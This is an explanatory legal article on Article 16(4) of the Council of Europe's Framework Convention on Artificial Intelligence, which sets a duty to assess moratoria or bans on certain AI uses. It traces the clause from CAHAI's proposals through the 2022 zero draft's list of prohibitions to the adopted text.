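# Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe AI Convention: the duty to assess the need for a moratorium or ban

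## What Article 16(4) says and the treaty it belongs to

Article 16(4) is a clause in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, an international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The clause says that every party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI systems, where that party considers those uses incompatible with respect for human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024, treaty series no. 225). A party is a state, or the European Union, that is legally bound by the Convention. Signing alone does not make a signatory a party.

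The clause requires parties to assess the need for a moratorium or ban, but it does not itself prohibit any use of AI. A party that makes the assessment in good faith and decides against a ban has complied with the clause, whatever its other duties under human rights law. The English text makes the assessment compulsory with the verb "shall". The equally authentic French text, printed beside the English in a bilingual edition (Council of Europe, 2024), imposes the same duty with "évalue la nécessité d'un moratoire, d'une interdiction", in the present tense that French treaties normally use for obligations.

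### The Council of Europe and its committees

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which the European Court of Human Rights applies. People often confuse the organisation with the European Union, partly because every EU state is also a member (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025).

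The EU can pass regulations that apply directly to companies and public bodies across its member states, such as the EU AI Act, whose Article 5 prohibits a list of AI practices outright. The Council of Europe cannot do this. It draws up treaties, which bind only the states and organisations that agree to them. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Act directly regulates those who supply and use AI systems, public or private, while the Convention obliges states to do the regulating. The EU can join such treaties in its own name, and it ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

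A framework convention sets broad principles and leaves states wide discretion over how to carry them out, whereas an ordinary convention imposes more concrete obligations and can give rights to individuals. Stoyanova notes that the Council of Europe has seldom chosen the framework form. An earlier example is its 1998 treaty on national minorities. The AI Convention is still binding. Article 1(2) obliges each party to "adopt or maintain" legislative, administrative or other measures that give effect to it, and the word "maintain" lets a party count laws it already has. The preamble also leaves room for further instruments on specific issues, so parties could later agree a separate text on particular uses of AI. A framework convention can also contain prohibitions, as the first full draft of this treaty did.

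The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, consists of the member states' foreign ministers. In September 2019 it set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to study whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI published a feasibility study in December 2020 and adopted a final paper on possible elements of a legal framework in December 2021. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the text between June 2022 and March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024.

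States from outside Europe took part in the CAI's negotiations as observers. The Explanatory Report, the Council of Europe's (2024) official commentary on the treaty, lists the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay, and also the Holy See. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry had observer seats. The drafters were therefore writing for governments with very different legal systems, and several of those governments have no tie to the European Court of Human Rights.

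### The weight of the Explanatory Report

Article 16(4) is short and defines none of its terms, so readers often turn to the Explanatory Report for its meaning. The report states at the outset that it "does not constitute an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the Convention, although it may help readers understand the provisions.

The modest wording goes back to an old compromise. Stoyanova recounts that in 1965 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked for the preparatory papers of the organisation's treaties to be made public. The Committee of Ministers refused because the experts' working documents were confidential, but agreed that it would be appropriate to publish a report that helped people apply a treaty without revealing what any delegation had argued. An explanatory report is thus a negotiated document that contains what the drafters were willing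 to put on record together.

Legally, the Explanatory Report is an aid to interpreting the Convention. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words in their context and in light of its purpose (Article 31), and may draw on supplementary material such as preparatory work (Article 32). Stoyanova thinks the Explanatory Report can be used under either article. In both cases it is useful evidence of meaning but cannot add a condition that the treaty lacks. For example, according to the Report, parties should consider moratoria and bans only for a use of AI that poses "an unacceptable risk" to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but Article 16 does not contain that phrase. A government that banned a use because of a lesser risk would depart from the Report, but it is hard to see how it would breach the Convention,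 since Article 22 preserves each party's freedom to give wider protection than the treaty requires.

### Paragraph 4 within Article 16

Article 16 is the only article in Chapter V, on assessing and mitigating risks. Its first three paragraphs describe what most regulators would recognise as ordinary risk management. Paragraph 1 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose, by considering actual and potential impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

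Paragraph 2 requires those measures to take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and probable the harm is. Where appropriate, they must consider the views of people whose rights the system may affect. They must apply repeatedly through the system's life, which the Explanatory Report treats as running from design to retirement, and they must include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before first use and again after significant modification. Paragraph 3 requires parties to have measures that seek to ensure that adverse impacts are "adequately addressed", and what the parties learn should inform their risk management.

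If a welfare agency wants software to score benefit claims for likely fraud, paragraphs 1 to 3 require the state to ensure that someone assesses whether the scores will treat one group unfairly, tests the software where appropriate, monitors it in operation, keeps records and corrects what goes wrong. Under the Explanatory Report, the state may do this through general rules that sort systems into risk categories or by assigning the work to the agencies and firms that run them. All of these steps are meant to make the system fit to use.

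Paragraph 4 covers cases where the measures in the earlier paragraphs may not be enough. If a party considers a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it must assess whether to suspend, prohibit or otherwise restrict that use. The Explanatory Report suggests that parties first examine whether any measures could mitigate the risk. Unlike the EU AI Act, the Convention does not sort uses into risk levels, a difference Stoyanova discusses at length. Paragraph 4 is the closest the Convention comes to a category of intolerable uses, and it lets each party decide which uses belong there.

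The Convention does not define "moratorium" or "ban". In ordinary usage, a moratorium suspends an activity for a set time or until certain conditions are met. A government might, for example, halt live facial recognition by police for two years, or until an independent body has shown that error rates are acceptable. A ban has no built-in end and lasts until the government lifts it. In practice the two may differ less than this suggests, because the Explanatory Report recommends review procedures for both, with reversal possible once the risk has fallen or adequate safeguards exist. The words "other appropriate measures" also allow a party to restrict a use without halting it, for instance by requiring a judge's authorisation.

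### Whom and what the Convention covers

Paragraph 4 applies only within the Convention's scope, which Article 3 defines. The Convention covers activities in the lifecycle of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it treats the public and private sectors differently.

The Convention's rules apply in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The Explanatory Report interprets "public authority" broadly to include regional and municipal bodies, and private persons when they exercise official powers. A company that runs a risk-scoring tool for a prison service under contract is therefore covered, and the state cannot avoid its duty under Article 16(4) by outsourcing the work.

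For the rest of the private sector, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. It can either apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to private actors or take "other appropriate measures", which, according to the Explanatory Report, can be administrative or even voluntary. Each party must declare its choice and can change it later. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU and Norway have chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU's declaration names the AI Act as its means of applying the principles and obligations.

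Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, since both let states decide what rules private firms will face. The difference is clearer for paragraph 4. Article 16 sits in Chapter V, so a party that picks the first option must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on private uses it considers incompatible with human rights. These could include an employer's use of emotion-reading software. A party that picks the second option must still deal with the risks of such software, but the Convention does not oblige it to consider a moratorium or ban on private use.

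National security is the next limit. Article 3(2) provides that a party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities related to the protection of its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions. Paragraph 4 therefore does not bind parties for a large share of state surveillance. If an intelligence service uses AI to search private messages for foreign spies, the government has no duty under the Convention to assess whether that use should stop, although it may choose to do so. According to the Explanatory Report, the Convention still covers ordinary police work if national security interests are not at stake. It also covers a dual-use system when an agency uses it for a purpose other than national security. The treaty does not define national security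 interests, so in practice each party will be the first to decide what its own are.

Article 3(4) places anything relating to national defence outside "the scope of this Convention", wording that the drafters took from the Council of Europe's founding statute. This exclusion is more absolute than the one for national security, which only excuses a party from applying the Convention's rules. Article 16(4) therefore gives no state a duty to consider banning autonomous weapons, for example, though other international law still governs their use.

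Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems that developers have not yet released for use, unless tests or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory experiment on stored data would usually fall outside the Convention. A trial of face-matching cameras on a busy street would probably fall within it, because the trial could affect the rights of people walking past. The exemption takes fairly little from paragraph 4, which concerns "uses". But it makes the paragraph a poor basis for demanding a halt to the development of a whole class of AI before release. Article 22 leaves a government free to impose such a halt, but paragraph 4 does not oblige it to consider one.

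Article 34 allows only one reservation, for federal states whose constitutions divide powers between the central government and the regions. A state therefore cannot ratify the Convention while opting out of Article 16(4).

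## CAHAI's proposals on prohibited uses, 2019 to 2021

CAHAI received its mandate in September 2019 and set out its position on bans in the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), dated 17 December. The committee recommended a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater danger. It said states should also take a precautionary approach, which could include prohibitions, when a system poses a significant risk in a specific context and it is highly uncertain whether the harm could be reversed.

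Under CAHAI's proposals, a state would first assess, in context, how far an application endangered human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If the risk was "significant" or its extent was unclear, and existing law offered no adequate way to mitigate it, the state should consider further regulation, or restrictions that allowed exceptional and controlled use. It should consider a ban or moratorium, which CAHAI called "red lines", only "where essential".

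The committee gave two examples of uses that "might fall under red lines". One was remote biometric recognition, which identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, and other AI tracking, where these risk leading to mass surveillance or to social scoring (rating people on their conduct or characteristics). The other was the covert manipulation of individuals by AI. CAHAI still allowed such uses exceptionally if the law specifically provided for them, if they were necessary in a democratic society and proportionate to a legitimate aim, and if they took place in controlled environments and, where applicable, for a limited time. The European Convention on Human Rights sets a similar test for interference with private life. Police use of biometric recognition to find a kidnapped child might meet CAHAI's conditions, but a permanent camera network that identifies every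 passer-by almost certainly would not.

CAHAI also argued that states should agree on red lines together, because a government that bans a technology alone may fear that its companies will lose ground to foreign competitors. An international agreement addresses that concern by holding everyone to the same rule. The argument is much weaker if each state draws its own red lines, as Article 16(4) now allows.

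### The case for a framework convention

The Council of Europe study also compared an ordinary convention with the looser framework convention. CAHAI did not choose between them, but it identified three advantages of the framework form. First, it carries a lower risk of failure. CAHAI feared that states would refuse to sign or ratify an "overly prescriptive and rigid" treaty, or that wide ratification would hold back useful research and innovation. Second, it leaves states broad discretion over implementation. Third, it lets the parties agree on principles first and add detail later in protocols, which are supplementary treaties.

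The committee also recognised that concrete binding rules would give states and companies legal certainty and protect individuals strongly, and that an ordinary convention could avoid excessive detail too. It noted that a framework treaty with protocols might become complicated and harder to comply with, and that states would have to ratify each protocol separately.

For bans, the third advantage matters most. CAHAI pointed to the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine, which works much like a framework convention though it is not called one. That treaty set out general principles, and a later protocol prohibited the cloning of human beings. The AI treaty could likewise set out principles first, with a protocol banning a specific practice once enough states wanted one. The drawback is that a state opposed to the ban can stay out of the protocol and remain a party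 to the main treaty.

### The consultation of spring 2021

CAHAI next consulted institutions through an online questionnaire, which was open from 30 March to 9 May 2021 and received 260 replies. Its secretariat summarised them in the Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021). Among respondents, 31% came from civil society, 28% from government and public administration, 20% from academia, 19% from business and under 2% from the internet's technical community. Most respondents (234) were based in Europe.

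One question was what should happen to AI systems "proven to violate human rights or undermine democracy or the rule of law". While 54.6% of respondents chose a ban, 34.2% chose "other", 6.2% no ban and 4.2% no opinion. A moratorium was not among the options. The secretariat inferred that a majority of those who chose "other" could have supported strict regulation, possibly with a moratorium, but this is a guess, since it also noted that too few of them had explained their answers. One government instead proposed banning systems whose very purpose conflicts with human rights, such as social scoring, and putting growing pressure on developers to repair the rest, with rising penalties.

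Three further questions concerned systems that pose a risk but have not yet been shown to violate anything. The options in these questions did include a moratorium, along with binding law and self-regulation through ethics guidelines or voluntary certification.

| Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Ban | Moratorium | Binding law | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High impact, high probability | 28.8% | 10.8% | 51.9% | 5.4% |
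| Low impact, high probability | 4.2% | 4.6% | 57.7% | 28.5% |
| High impact, low probability | 6.9% | 13.5% | 61.2% | 13.5% |

The remaining 4 to 5% in each row chose "none of the above" or "no opinion", or did not answer.

Support for bans fell from 55% when the harm was proven to 29% when it was a serious risk, but some of that fall probably comes from the different answer options. Respondents who wanted strict rules short of a ban could choose "binding law" in the later questions, but only "other" in the first. The categories also overlap, because a state normally bans something by passing a binding law. The table clearly shows that these institutions had little faith in self-regulation for serious risks, and that about 40% of them wanted to halt the most dangerous systems, permanently or temporarily.

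Respondents disagreed more when asked about a specific technology. About 78% agreed that public institutions should not use AI to promote or discredit a way of life or opinion (the questionnaire's example was social scoring). Only 53% agreed that the law should prohibit facial recognition in public spaces, while 25% disagreed and 22% were indifferent or had no opinion. The secretariat found no consensus on facial recognition and described some positions as irreconcilable. In written comments on risky applications, civil society organisations used the word "surveillance" almost 200 times, the public sector just under 20 times and business barely ten times.

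In its reply, CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, favoured considering a moratorium on police use of facial recognition, where the risk to rights was high, until robust safeguards and effective limits were in place. It added that the danger was greater in Council of Europe states outside the EU, which lacked equivalent data protection law. It cited Russia, then still a member state, where the authorities had used the technology to identify and arrest protesters.

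These percentages do not measure public opinion, or even the opinion of European institutions in general, because the respondents selected themselves and a small charity's reply counted as much as a ministry's. Some replies were also coordinated. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, or ECNL (2021), wrote a guide with model answers for other civil society groups and asked them to pass it on. This is ordinary campaigning, but replies that follow a common script are not independent judgements, and nobody knows how many did. The secretariat also published only overall totals for the questions on bans, so the figures cannot show whether governments, which would have to negotiate and ratify the treaty, supported bans less than campaigners did. A survey of this kind is better at showing the range of positions and the arguments behind them. Here, agreement on banning rights violations in the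 abstract did not extend to facial recognition, the technology that drew the most comment.

### A firmer proposal from civil society

ECNL's *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights*, addressed to the European Commission, drew on CAHAI's study but proposed its own scheme. Every AI system would begin with a human rights impact assessment. A regulator or independent expert would oversee it, not the developer, and affected communities would contribute. The assessors would first ask whether the technology works for its purpose, whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same result, and whether the purpose is legitimate. If the answers were bad enough, the process could end there.

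The outcome would then depend on how severe the impact was:

- If a system was inherently incompatible with fundamental rights, democracy or the rule of law, the state would ban it permanently. ECNL put in this group facial recognition and remote biometric recognition that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance, and also risk assessment tools for criminal justice.
- If the impact was severe, the state would impose a moratorium and order a new assessment when it ended. ECNL insisted that a ban had to be a genuine possible result of the second assessment, "if not the default one".
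- All other systems would go through a risk assessment with at least five levels, and developers and users would have to put the matching safeguards in place before deployment.

Where uncertainty made a risk hard to measure, assessors would rate it higher, not lower.

ECNL's scheme differs from CAHAI's approach mainly in that a finding of incompatibility leads directly to a ban. Under Article 16(4), such a finding leads only to an assessment of whether a ban is needed. The obvious objection to ECNL's scheme is that even a harmless scheduling tool would need a human rights assessment. Citing time and resources, CAHAI later proposed a short initial review for every system and a full assessment only where there were clear and objective signs of risk.

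### Paragraph 21 of "Possible elements"

CAHAI adopted its final recommendations at a meeting from 30 November to 2 December 2021. They appear in the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2021), and paragraph 21 describes a procedure for bans. For example, suppose a city's police want cameras that compare the face of everyone on a shopping street with a watch list.

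CAHAI wanted the treaty to establish a common method for classifying the risk of AI systems, with categories such as "low risk", "high risk" and "unacceptable risk" and concrete, clear and objective criteria. An initial review would classify a system and show whether it needed a full assessment of its impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That assessment could cover the system's scale, the accuracy of its data, the involvement of vulnerable people, the likelihood and extent of harm, and whether the harm was reversible. Its results could change the initial classification.

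Second, someone must find "on an objective basis" that the cameras pose an unacceptable risk. This was a higher threshold than in the 2020 study, under which a significant or even an unknown risk could start the discussion of a ban. A government that did not know how the cameras would affect public life could therefore have invoked the study more easily than the later text.

The third step allows a ban only as a last resort, when careful examination shows that there are "no other feasible and equally efficient measures" for mitigating the risk. An alternative rules out a ban only if it meets both conditions. For example, a ban is not justified if requiring police to get a judge's permission for each search would reduce the risk as much, but it remains available if that requirement would remove only half the risk. The wording therefore does not oblige a state to try every weaker measure before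 it acts.

If the cameras fail this test, the fourth step is a full or partial moratorium or ban. CAHAI did not define "partial", but a state could presumably forbid live matching in streets and still allow it at passport gates.

As a last step, CAHAI wanted procedures for reversing a ban or moratorium, again on an objective basis, if the risk fell far enough or new safeguards made it acceptable. In 2020 it had discussed lifting only moratoria, for instance once certification and continuous monitoring could guarantee people's rights. A year later it extended the idea to bans.

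CAHAI drew attention to two applications: social scoring that determines access to essential services, and the use of biometrics to identify or categorise people or to infer their characteristics or emotions, particularly where this leads to mass surveillance. It did not mention covert manipulation, which the 2020 study had named. This fits the consultation, where respondents most often picked scoring, police facial recognition and emotion analysis at work as the greatest risks, from a list that omitted covert manipulation, but it does not prove that the replies caused the change. CAHAI said only that the two applications "may require particular attention", and it allowed for "possible legitimate exceptions". The zero draft of 2022 turned both into prohibitions.

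In paragraph 21, CAHAI thought that the possibility of a moratorium or ban "should also be considered" for research and development of certain systems that present an unacceptable risk. This was more tentative than its recommendation on use, and paragraph 23 made free research the general rule, subject to certain limitations. The proposal still went further than the adopted Convention, which mostly exempts research and development.

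### A possible ban, but no list of bans

CAHAI recommended that the treaty "provide for the possibility" of a moratorium or ban, but not that it ban any named practice. Under paragraph 21, a state that had ratified the treaty could classify a scoring system as an unacceptable risk, find no adequate alternative to a ban, and still have no express duty to impose one. CAHAI also did not specify whether each state would decide alone or the parties would decide together. Elsewhere in the document, it said an impact assessment could consider whether a system was a "red line" application under domestic or international law, which suggests it expected at least some prohibitions to come from outside the treaty.

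CAHAI used stronger language in paragraph 49, where it wrote that a risk-based approach entails "applying prohibitive measures, as necessary" when mitigation is not sufficient. But that paragraph is in a chapter on a non-binding model for impact assessments, which was to supplement the treaty, so it is weak evidence that CAHAI wanted a binding duty to prohibit.

Civil society organisations that had taken part in CAHAI's work were disappointed. ECNL's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021), published the day after the final meeting, said that the recommendations "fall far short of what is needed". The commentary *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI* reports that ECNL also objected to how CAHAI had treated national security and military uses. CAHAI had placed national defence outside the treaty and left national security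 for further consideration.

Any parliament can already ban an AI system under its own law, but CAHAI's proposed clause on possible bans would have added a common test. A government that favoured street cameras would have had to apply the same criteria as every other party, rather than simply declare that the cameras did not concern it. It would have found a classification of "unacceptable risk" hard to explain away, even without a duty to act on it. The test would also have given opponents of a ban grounds to argue that the risk was too low or that a milder measure would be enough. Article 16(4) imposes a duty to assess, which paragraph 21 did not expressly contain, but it leaves each party to decide which uses call for the assessment. CAHAI's text was firmer in that it included a common risk classification and an objective test, which Article 16(4) lacks.

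## How a list of bans became a duty to assess, 2022 to 2024

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written by the chair of the CAI and dated 30 June 2022, went further than CAHAI had recommended. It kept CAHAI's idea that states should be able to ban dangerous AI systems (Article 13) and added a list of practices that every party had to ban (Article 14). The list was gone by January 2023, and the weaker clause that replaced it changed twice more before the Convention was finished.

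### The zero draft of June 2022

Article 13 obliged each party to "provide for the possibility" of a full or partial moratorium or ban on AI systems that posed an unacceptable risk. States would identify these systems with an assessment method based on a model in the treaty's appendix, which was still blank. A state should consider a ban only if it had an objective basis for finding the risk unacceptable and "no other measures available" to mitigate it. Read literally, this test was harder to meet than CAHAI's, because a safeguard that worked less well than a ban might have been enough to rule one out. States also had to set up independent review procedures so that they could lift a ban once the risk had fallen.

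Article 14 had no such test. It listed three practices that "shall be banned":

- public authorities' use of AI with biometrics to identify or categorise people or to infer their emotions;
- social scoring that determines access to essential services, if people suffer in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or if their treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to their behaviour;
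- any other use by public authorities for purposes that are incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, pursue no legitimate aim and are not necessary in a democratic society.

CAHAI had allowed for legitimate exceptions, but the biometric ban had none. Read literally, it would have banned automatic passport gates. The ban on social scoring also covered private companies. The third item was vaguer, and the word "and" in it meant a government could argue that an unnecessary use fell outside the ban if it had a legitimate aim.

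A party would have found the listed bans hard to avoid. Article 26 allowed no reservations. Article 4 excluded national defence from the treaty but not national security. The clause that let states restrict rights on security grounds applied only to procedural rights, such as the right to know that an AI system had played a part in a decision. An intelligence agency's use of facial recognition would therefore have come under the ban. Article 18(2) also required parties to have "efficient procedures" for imposing a moratorium or ban on the design and development of a system, as well as its application.

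It is less clear how committed the chair was to the list. Article 14 banned the practices outright, but according to Sweden's comments, the draft commentary described them as "a few examples of the systems which may require particular attention", which is close to CAHAI's cautious phrase.

### The written comments of September 2022

The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dated 8 September, contains replies from only seven of the 46 member states and from one observer state, Japan. France, Germany and the United States are not among them. The compilation is good evidence of what those particular governments thought, but not of where the majority stood.

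Japan objected most broadly. It listed every paragraph of Articles 13, 14 and 18 among the provisions that seemed "too ambitious" and doubtful in practice. It gave no reasons specific to bans, and the same list included the right to human review of decisions and the duty to adopt a risk assessment method, so Japan seems to have objected to detailed obligations in general.

Malta agreed that states should regulate social scoring but objected in principle to doing so in a treaty on technology, because the proposed rules would restrict the use of AI in an activity without restricting the activity itself. If it is wrong to deny someone housing because of a social score, it is presumably just as wrong when a clerk calculates the score by hand. The usual reply is that AI makes it practical to score a whole population. Switzerland, without referring to the list, also wanted the treaty to regulate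 harmful effects rather than AI as such, and asked for as much leeway as possible in designing national mechanisms.

Sweden did not oppose the list but asked why the chair had chosen biometrics and social scoring, and how the committee would make the final selection if these practices were only examples. Türkiye thought the draft was too general for a binding treaty. It argued that CAHAI had already worked out the details in long debates between member states, and that the CAI should bring that work back, above all on risk levels and on bans and moratoria.

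The clearest support for the bans came from bodies that would not have to ratify the treaty. The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, a Council of Europe body, welcomed the ban on social scoring. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, welcomed all three prohibitions but saw no good reason to limit two of them to public authorities, given the power of large technology firms. It proposed a wider ban on biometric recognition, with an exception for healthcare, and a new ban on AI that deceives people or exploits their vulnerabilities. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, also wanted the third prohibition to cover private entities.

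ALLAI and the jurists both took the biometric ban's phrase "to identify, categorise or infer emotions of individuals" to cover only emotions or categorisation, which is narrower than the wording suggests. The jurists proposed new wording to make sure the ban also covered identifying a person. The committee would have had to rewrite the article in any case, since specialist lawyers could doubt whether it banned facial recognition.

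Microsoft said that police use of facial recognition could improve public safety, and it preferred safeguards to a ban. It wanted suppliers and police forces to test the systems for differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and police to publish their rules for using them. But it accepted a prohibition on uses based on protected characteristics such as race or religion. The Istanbul Bar Association suggested a limited exception for policing. It also asked the drafters to explain how "prohibited" practices under Article 14 differed from "unacceptable" systems under Article 13, because the two words seemed to mean much the same.

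### The EU asks for more time

The CAI met from 21 to 23 September 2022 to discuss the draft. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which attended as an observer, told its members in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022) that the treaty might eventually ban AI in certain contexts, but that how it would do so was undecided. Article 14 was still in the text then, so the ICC evidently did not regard the article as settled.

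At the same meeting the European Commission unexpectedly asked for more time to align the treaty with the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal. According to Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022), the request effectively barred EU member states from negotiating individually until the Commission had a mandate to speak for them. The committee moved its November meeting to January 2023.

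The Commission had set out its reasons a month earlier. In the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), it argued that the zero draft and the AI Act overlapped so much that the EU alone had the power to negotiate. It did not single out Article 14, but its summary of the AI Act proposal shows how far the two texts diverged:

| Practice | Zero draft, Article 14 | AI Act as the Commission proposed it |
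|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification | Banned for all public authorities | Banned for police only in real time, at a distance and in public spaces, with exceptions |
| Emotion recognition | Banned for public authorities | Allowed if people are told about it |
| Social scoring | Harmful scoring for essential services banned, public or private | Banned for public authorities |

The Commission also held that the AI Act, once in force, would prevent member states from adding their own restrictions unless the Act allowed them. If an EU state had ratified the zero draft, the treaty would have required it to ban police emotion recognition, while EU law might then have forbidden the ban. The draft let EU states apply EU rules among themselves, but only without prejudice to the treaty's purpose and its full application with other parties, so this provision probably would not have removed the conflict.

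In October the EU's governments discussed instructions for the Commission. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) contained two versions of them. Under both, the treaty had to be consistent with the AI Act, take account of the interests of law enforcement, strengthen cooperation with non-European countries that might join, and let parties protect people more strongly than it required. Neither version's aims for the treaty's content mentioned bans. Six days later, in its *Opinion 20/2022 on the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022), the EDPS, the EU's data protection watchdog, recommended adding a ban on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. In November the governments authorised the Commission to negotiate, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

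In a joint statement summarised in CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development*, eight civil society groups urged the EU to reconsider the delay. A statement in AlgorithmWatch's *Council of Europe treaty on AI* opposed aligning the treaty with the AI Act, because the Act regulated certain AI systems according to risk, whereas the treaty was supposed to be based on fundamental rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law.

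### From the revised draft to the adopted text

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January and prepared by the chair with the secretariat, does not contain the list. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* mentions a "zero point one" draft, which may be the same document or an intermediate one. In either case, the list disappeared between the end of June 2022 and early January 2023. The committee's first reading began from the revised text, so negotiators started their detailed work without a list.

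Article 24(3) of the revised draft still required each party to provide for the possibility of a moratorium or ban, but only where "the competent domestic authority" considered it appropriate and necessary. The chair had also removed the category of unacceptable risk, the last-resort test, the independent review, the appendix and the procedures in Article 18(2). Some of these changes weakened the clause, but removing the last-resort test made a ban easier to justify, because a government no longer had to show that nothing else would work.

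The new Article 5 partly kept the criteria of the third prohibition. It required any interference with human rights from a public authority's use of AI to be lawful, compatible with the core values of democratic societies and necessary for a legitimate public interest. European human rights law already sets much the same conditions for interfering with many rights, so the article would have added few new obligations for parties to the European Convention on Human Rights.

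In July the clause became firmer again. Article 15(3) of the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required parties to "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI "considered incompatible" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A mechanism, such as a regulator with the staff and power to suspend a system, is more than a legal possibility. But the wording did not specify who would judge a use incompatible, and an asterisk marked the whole article as a proposal by the chair that the committee had not yet discussed.

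The same wording appears as Article 16(3) in the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December, after the second reading. By then the whole of Article 16 was in square brackets, which negotiators use for text they have not agreed. The requirement to have mechanisms was therefore never an agreed commitment that governments could later withdraw.

The CAI finished the text in March 2024. Article 16(4) now required each party to "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban, rather than to put mechanisms in place, and left the party to judge whether a use was incompatible. Replacing "and" with "or" before "the rule of law" also widened the clause slightly, making clear that a use need only be incompatible with one of the three values.

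| Version | What the state must do | Who judges | Practices named? | Development covered? | Last-resort test and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAHAI, paragraph 21 (2021) | Treaty should "provide for the possibility" of a ban | Not specified, but on an objective basis | Two, as examples | To be considered for certain systems | Both in the proposed clause |
| Zero draft (June 2022) | Provide for the possibility of a ban (Art. 13); ban listed practices (Art. 14) | State, using a common method (Art. 13); the treaty itself (Art. 14) | Two, plus a residual class | Yes, in Art. 18(2) | Both in Art. 13; neither in Art. 14 |
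| Revised zero draft (January 2023) | Provide for the possibility of a ban | Competent domestic authority | No | No, "applications" only | Neither |
| July and December 2023 drafts | Put mechanisms in place | Not specified | No | No, "uses" only | Neither |
| Adopted Article 16(4) (2024) | Assess the need for a ban | The party | No | No, "uses" only | Neither in the treaty; both recommended in the Explanatory Report |

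### Police emotion recognition under each version

Suppose police film suspects during interviews and use software that infers from their faces whether they are afraid or angry. Officers use the result to decide whom to question further.

CAHAI's recommendations, which listed this use as an example, would have required the state to be able to ban it, but only as a last resort.

Under Article 14 of the zero draft, the police would have had to stop using the software, even if it was accurate, a judge had approved it or the suspect had consented. But a private employer could have run the same program on job applicants unless the state chose to ban that under Article 13. If the police had used software that inferred fear from the wording of a written statement, the biometric ban would probably not have applied either, and opponents would have had to rely on the vague third prohibition.

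The revised zero draft would have let the interviews continue unless the competent authority, which might be the interior ministry, thought a ban appropriate and necessary. The police would still have had to show that any interference with the suspect's rights was lawful and necessary. Under the July and December drafts, the state would have needed to have a working procedure for halting such software in place before any dispute arose. A suspect's lawyer could then have asked why nobody had used the procedure, although the drafts gave the lawyer no right to start it.

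Under the adopted clause, a government that considers the interviews acceptable does not have to assess the need for a ban, though the risk management rules in the rest of Article 16 still apply.

### Why the wording changed

The list disappeared in 2022, more than a year before the softer verb appeared in 2024, and the two changes may have different causes.

The EU's intervention is the best-documented pressure on the list. The Commission wanted consistency with the AI Act, Article 14 conflicted with the proposed Act, and the chair dropped the article within four months of the Commission's request. But no public document states that the chair dropped it for that reason. A shorter list copied from the AI Act proposal would also have been consistent, at least for the moment. The most likely reason for having no list at all is that the EU was still negotiating its own, and any copy might soon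 have been out of date. This is an inference, and the EDPS's recommendation shows that at least one EU body wanted the treaty to contain a prohibition.

The wish for signatories outside Europe also predates the change. In a 2021 paper for the Council of Europe, CAHAI recommended drafting the treaty so that states from other regions could join, and cited the organisation's cybercrime convention, which then had 66 parties. On 30 June 2022, the date on the zero draft, the Committee of Ministers instructed the CAI to focus on "general common principles", to keep the treaty open to non-member states and to take account of other legal frameworks, including those still under development. A list of unconditional bans fitted these instructions badly, so the chair could have removed it to follow them, without pressure from any particular government. At least one potential signatory outside Europe,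 Japan, did object to Articles 13 and 14 in its comments.

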